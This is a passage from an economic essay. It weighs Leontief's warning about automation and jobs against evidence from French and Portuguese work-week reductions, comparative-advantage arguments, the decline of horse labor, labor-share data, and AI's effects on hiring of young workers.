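Portugal repeated the German method by law. In 1996 the government cut the standard week from 44 hours to 40, forbade employers to lower monthly pay, and offered them no subsidy. Asai, Lopes and Tondini (2024), in *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours*, compared firms that had to cut hours with firms already at 40. In the affected firms, hourly wages rose by 6 percent, employment fell by about 2 percent, and sales fell by 4 percent. The firms reduced employment mostly by hiring fewer people rather than dismissing workers.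 Job losses were larger in industries that used a lot of capital, as one would expect if more expensive labor led employers to use machines instead, as Leontief had warned.

Firms that had shortened their week earlier, through agreements with unions, did not lose jobs or sales. Asai and colleagues think these firms were probably the ones for which a shorter week cost least, so the result may not support Leontief's faith in negotiation.

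France came closer to his design. From 2000, the government cut the working week from 39 hours to 35 with no change in pay, which raised the hourly wage by 11.4 percent. It also gave employers payroll tax cuts for low-paid workers. The law applied to firms with at least 20 workers two years before it applied to smaller ones. In the best recent study, *The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (2026), Carry, Montialoux and colleagues use that delay to compare firms just above the 20-worker threshold with firms just below it. They also separate the effects of the shorter week from those of the tax cuts, using differences in how many full-time workers each firm had and how much tax it stood to save.

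They found that the shorter week alone would have reduced employment by 4 percent, and that the tax cuts fully offset this loss. With both in place, total hours fell by 6 percent and output by only 1 percent. The tax cuts were expensive, at 63 percent of a year's wage for each job saved. The reform was meant to create jobs, but the number of jobs did not rise. In *The Unequal Effects of Shorter Workweeks*, an abstract of the same research, Roussille, Carry and colleagues (2026) add that employment and earnings fell among lower-skilled workers, while firms hired enough higher-skilled workers to make up for their shorter hours.

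France paid public money to employers and Leontief wanted to pay it to workers, but both arrangements limit how much a shorter week raises the cost of labor. The French result suggests that he was right about the need for outside money. It is also less of a failure by his standard than by the French government's. He wanted to avoid mass layoffs when the economy needed fewer hours of work, and French firms used 6 percent fewer hours with the same number of employees. However, the law itself caused that fall in hours, so the reform doesn't show what a shorter week would do when machines are already reducing the demand for labor.

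Wider comparisons give little support to the hope that shorter hours would create jobs. In *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions*, Batut, Garnero and Tondini (2022) studied five European reforms between 1995 and 2007, including the Portuguese and French ones. Employment did not rise in the industries with the most affected workers, and they could statistically reject that new hiring had made up for all the lost hours. The estimated effect on jobs was negative but too uncertain to establish a loss.

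Zwickl, Disslbacher and Stagl (2016), in *Work-sharing for a sustainable economy*, went further and argued that even the most critical studies had produced no credible evidence of job losses. The more recent work on Portugal and France makes that position harder to hold for cuts in hours at full pay without a subsidy. They also concluded that researchers seem to agree that work sharing saved jobs in the United States during the Great Depression and in Europe after the 2008 financial crisis. That conclusion is more useful to Leontief, but many of the later European programs were temporary, and he was preparing for a permanent decline in work.

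Governments are still shortening the work week, but mostly without the second half of Leontief's proposal. Carry and colleagues list cuts at unchanged pay and without payroll tax relief in Colombia in 2021 (from 48 hours to 42), Chile in 2023 (from 45 to 40) and Mexico in 2026 (from 48 to 40). A Spanish proposal, which also had no measure to offset employers' costs, failed in 2025. A Brazilian proposal was still pending in July 2026.

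## The economists' reply and the record since 1982

### Cheaper pins

Most economists accepted that machines would keep replacing people in particular jobs, but they denied that total employment would fall. Bartlett put their case against Leontief most directly in 1984, starting with Adam Smith's pinmakers. Ten men working separately made a total of about ten pins a day, and they made 48,000 once they divided up the steps. If demand had stayed at ten pins a day, nearly all of them would have lost their jobs. But the price of a pin fell from a day's wages to almost nothing, so Bartlett assumed that many more people would buy pins. If they didn't, the customers or the owners would have money left over, and other people would find work making what they bought with it.

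Bartlett took a second argument from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who wrote that machinery mostly does things nobody could do without it and so replaces workmen "who have never been born". Leontief's example of a telephone exchange leaves this out because it assumes a fixed number of calls. No company would have hired enough operators to connect a modern country's calls by hand.

His third argument came from John Hicks. A firm gains from an invention only if it can make the same product with fewer resources. The resources it no longer needs can produce more of that product or something else, so national income rises. Bartlett concluded that nothing in theory shows that progress in a free market could fail to make everyone better off. This goes further than Hicks's argument, which is only about total income. National income can rise while wages fall, if the owners of the machines receive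 more than the whole gain. David Ricardo had worried about this in the early nineteenth century, and Bartlett thought Leontief was largely repeating him. Bartlett had little doubt that someone could build a theoretical model with Leontief's outcome, but he compared worrying about it to worrying about the sun burning out.

He could also point to a recent false alarm. Americans had worried a great deal about automation around 1960, and unemployment reached 6.5 percent in 1961, but by 1969 it had fallen to 3.4 percent. A national commission had meanwhile concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work".

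The AI researcher Nils Nilsson took Leontief's side in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984), arguing that new products and industries would not sustain employment because AI could do the new jobs as well. He welcomed the prospect because he thought most people would rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs. His objection identifies a weakness in Bartlett's case, since more spending on other goods creates work for people only if people are still the cheapest way to make those goods.

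### What comparative advantage promises

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, expected machines to become very capable. He replied that people would still have work because of comparative advantage. Even if a machine is better at everything, it is efficient to give a person any task for which the person gives up less of other output than the machine would.

Simon also expected wages to rise. According to Bartlett, he argued in 1965 that workers receive almost all the gains from automation unless it raises the interest rate. Suppose a worker uses a $100,000 machine and produces $40,000 a year. At 5 percent interest the machine costs $5,000 a year, which leaves $35,000 for the worker. A better machine at the same price raises output to $50,000. Its owner keeps the extra $10,000 at first, but the high profit attracts other investors, who need workers for their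 own machines and bid the wage up to $45,000. The reasoning holds as long as each new machine needs a worker.

Simon conceded that comparative advantage does not guarantee a wage people can live on. The forum essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows why with a farm that has one horse, one tractor and three acres to plow each day. The horse can plow 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). The tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but in the time it takes to plow an acre it could haul 10 ton-miles, while the horse could haul only 5, so the horse has the comparative advantage in plowing. The farmer can rent out any spare capacity for hauling.

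| | Acres plowed | Ton-miles hauled |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor alone | 3 | 20 |
| Tractor plows, horse hauls | 3 | 25 |
| Horse plows one acre, tractor does the rest | 3 | 30 |

The horse is therefore worth 10 ton-miles a day to the farmer. If hauling pays 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse is worth $1 a day, so it is worth keeping at a cost of 80 cents a day. Once enough trucks are on the road to push the rate down to 5 cents, the horse is worth only 50 cents a day and the farmer sells it, even though its comparative advantage in plowing has not changed.

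Machines also lower the cost of living, but this did not save the horse. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, and horses kept disappearing. In the discussion under the essay, its author suggested that the other costs of a horse, such as shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, had not fallen with the price of feed. Cheaper food would likewise do little for a worker whose largest expense is rent.

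Even so, the principle has prominent defenders. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, wrote that it "strongly suggests" most workers will still have useful tasks in a much more automated economy. They called it nonsensical that machines could have both an absolute and a comparative advantage in all activities. They are right about comparative advantage, because a machine that gives up less than a worker to do one task must give up more to do another. But a machine can have an absolute advantage in everything, as the tractor does in the example above.

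Near the end of their article, they acknowledge that some classes of workers may need public money on top of their wages, and that governments may have to provide more food, housing, education and health care. This is close to Leontief's income policy, but the two sides disagree about how many people would need it and how soon.

### A model of wages when machines can do everything

The author of the horse essay also sketched a small model of an economy in which machines can work with or without people. It is a forum comment rather than a developed theory, but it shows what the outcome depends on. Total output is

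Y = A × L^a × K₁^(1−a) + R × K₂

Here L is the number of workers and K₁ is the equipment they use. K₂ is equipment that works alone, such as robots. A and R measure how productive each arrangement is, and a is usually taken to be about two-thirds. Investors put their money wherever it earns more, so in the end both kinds of equipment earn the same return. With a at two-thirds, the wage is then proportional to

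A × √(A/R)

Better tools for people raise A and the wage, while better robots raise R and lower the wage. This is because investors shift money from equipping people to building robots, leaving each worker with less equipment. The wage falls unless A grows at least a third as fast as R. If R grows by 10 percent a year and A by 2 percent, the wage falls by nearly 2 percent a year and halves in about 39 years, even as total output rises rapidly.

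Nobody in this economy has to be unemployed, so Simon's claim about comparative advantage holds. But his claim about wages doesn't hold here, because the return on capital rises with R, and he had made an exception for rising interest rates. The model has only one kind of good and no customers who would rather deal with a person. Its growth rates are assumptions, and wages rise indefinitely if tools for people improve fast enough.

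### Peak horse

For most of the nineteenth century, new tasks did turn up for horses. According to Brynjolfsson and McAfee, the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railroads replaced the stagecoach. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* adds English examples. A horse towing a canal boat could move 50 times as much as one pulling a cart, but freight traffic grew so much that the country went on using as many horses as before. Railways cut the number of coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from twenty-nine a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. But the trains' passengers and goods had to be carried to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

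By 1960 only about three million horses and mules were left in the United States, more than 85 percent below the 1900 figure. Canals and railways had replaced horses in some tasks but left them plenty of others. Cars, trucks and tractors eventually took over nearly all of those. The change was slow at first. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5 percent had a tractor and no horses or mules.

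Mokyr and colleagues give much the same explanation for what became of the Luddites' fears. The machines of the early nineteenth century could replace only a limited range of human activities, while factories created jobs for mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and whole new industries followed. But factories quickly wiped out the handloom weavers after 1815, and workers' gains came late. By one estimate that Mokyr and colleagues cite, average real wages in Britain rose by less than 30 percent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s. Many estimates imply that workers waited longer than an average working life before their pay reflected the new productivity.

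Mokyr and colleagues admit that machines able to reason, see and make quick decisions make it "frighteningly plausible" that this time will be different. They doubt it mainly because earlier forecasters, including Ricardo, could not imagine the products and occupations to come. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, a reply to their article, answers that machines are for the first time replacing human brains rather than backs and hands, which leaves people with their smiles and whatever brainwork computers can't yet do. History supports Mokyr and colleagues' view that new occupations will appear, but it is much weaker evidence about who will fill them, because in every earlier case only people could.

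### Votes, shares and company

Brynjolfsson and McAfee accept that endless human wants do not guarantee employment, because endless demand for transport did not keep horses in work. They argue that people differ from horses in other ways, and that Leontief missed several of them. They count voting among these, which is a little unfair because Leontief had raised it himself in 1979 and 1983.

Their best economic argument is that customers often want a human being. People go to plays and sports to see what other people can do, and they return to a bar for the hospitality as well as the drinks. Good teachers and therapists depend on a personal bond. Such jobs can survive any improvement in machines, much as people still use horses for racing and pony rides. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee saw "a real possibility" that there would not be enough of these jobs.

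They also counted on skills that machines lacked in 2015, including common sense, setting goals and coming up with useful ideas, and thought machines were unlikely to replace human labor within the next decade. They were right about employment over that decade, but those skills are much less exclusively human than they were.

The remaining differences are about income. People can own capital and vote to share it. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend, $1,884 each in 2014, from a fund built on its oil revenue, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest a similar "robot dividend". The obstacle is that the poorer half of the population has generally owned about 5 percent of all wealth or less. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can also revolt if governments neglect displaced workers. These differences don't keep human labor valuable, but they give people ways to live well after it has lost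 its value, which was Leontief's own concern.

### Unemployment and pay since 1982

The unemployment record since 1982 clearly contradicts Leontief. The rise he had seen from one business cycle to the next stopped almost as soon as the essay came out. Conversable Economist lists several periods since then with rates of 5.5 percent or lower, and in 2019 unemployment fell to its lowest level since the 1960s. The rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026 (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

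The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, and some of its latest decline came from people who had stopped looking. Rainey reports that the labor force shrank by about 178,000 in November and by a million over the year. According to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), only 59.3 percent of adults had a job. The unemployment rate would leave out people who lost their jobs to machines and gave up looking. But retirements would also shrink the labor force, and one economist Rainey quotes thinks employers are short of workers, the opposite of what Leontief feared.

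The wage record since 1982 shows neither the fall that Leontief's argument implied nor the strong growth that Simon's implied. The horse essay notes that median real wages have not fallen since 1982 but have not risen much above their 1979 level. The federal series it uses for the 1979 comparison appears to cover only men, so it may understate the gains of workers as a whole. Hiring Lab (2026) reports that real hourly compensation in the first quarter of 2026 was 1.4 percent higher than a year earlier. By November prices were rising 3.7 percent a year and wages only 3 percent, but one year's inflation is poor evidence about technology.

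### The labor share

The labor share is a better test of the two views than wages are, because wages can rise while workers receive a smaller part of what the economy produces. Bartlett used it against Leontief, arguing that the share should have fallen if machines hurt labor. In his table, employees' pay rose from 63.4 percent of national income in 1930 to 75.6 percent in 1980 and was 75.2 percent in 1983.

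Leland Yeager, an economist who commented on the article and agreed with its conclusion, saw a flaw in the table. Employees were a growing part of the labor force because farmers and other self-employed people were taking jobs. Suppose a country's income is $100, of which employees earn $60, the self-employed $20 and owners of capital $20. If self-employed people who earn $15 of that total take jobs at the same income, employees' share rises from 60 to 75 percent, although nobody earns more. Yeager thought Bartlett's case did not need the tables, which he called "little more than decoration".

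The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a measure for all workers, which avoids this problem, though it has to estimate how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work. Labor's share was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to the newsletter Popular Information. It was 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025 (Fortune, 2026) and 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows a further drop of about 0.7 percent in the third quarter. If the share had been the same in mid-2026 as in early 2000, workers would have received about 21 percent more from the same output.

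A narrower measure supports the same conclusion. Pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

Leontief predicted a falling labor share, and it has fallen, although it was still 63.9 percent more than seventeen years after the essay. The figures also count against Simon's view that workers receive almost all the gains from automation. They do not prove that machines caused the decline, which began long before today's AI. Shopifreaks' *Workers’ share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026), citing the economist Gregory Daco, attributes the recent productivity gains to a decade of automation, capital spending, and a pullback in hiring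 by firms that had taken on too many people after the pandemic. Only automation is the mechanism Leontief described.

Income among households also became less equal. Bartlett had found no such trend up to 1982, when the top 5 percent received 16 percent of income, compared with 17.5 percent in 1947. Timothy Taylor of Conversable Economist concludes that Leontief was wrong to expect steadily rising unemployment, but that inequality rose and opportunities for low-skilled workers shrank. He thinks technology contributed to this by widening wage gaps. Leontief had concentrated on the division between wages and profits, so the inequality that followed was only partly the kind he had described.

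### Young workers and AI

The clearest sign that AI affects employment appears among people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The study's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, and the national unemployment rate supports that description.

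French data suggest how both can be true. In *Generative AI* (October 2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in the total number of employees. Firms can stop filling entry-level posts without dismissing anyone, so the loss falls on people who would otherwise have been hired.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November 2026 report by the news site Head Topics. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a weak market for young workers generally. A general slump would explain why young Americans in exposed jobs did worse than their peers only if those jobs were more sensitive to it. Overhiring after the pandemic could produce such a gap, and so could AI. If overhiring is the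 cause, the gap should close as firms start recruiting again, whereas a gap caused by AI should persist and spread to older workers as the systems take on tasks that now require experience.
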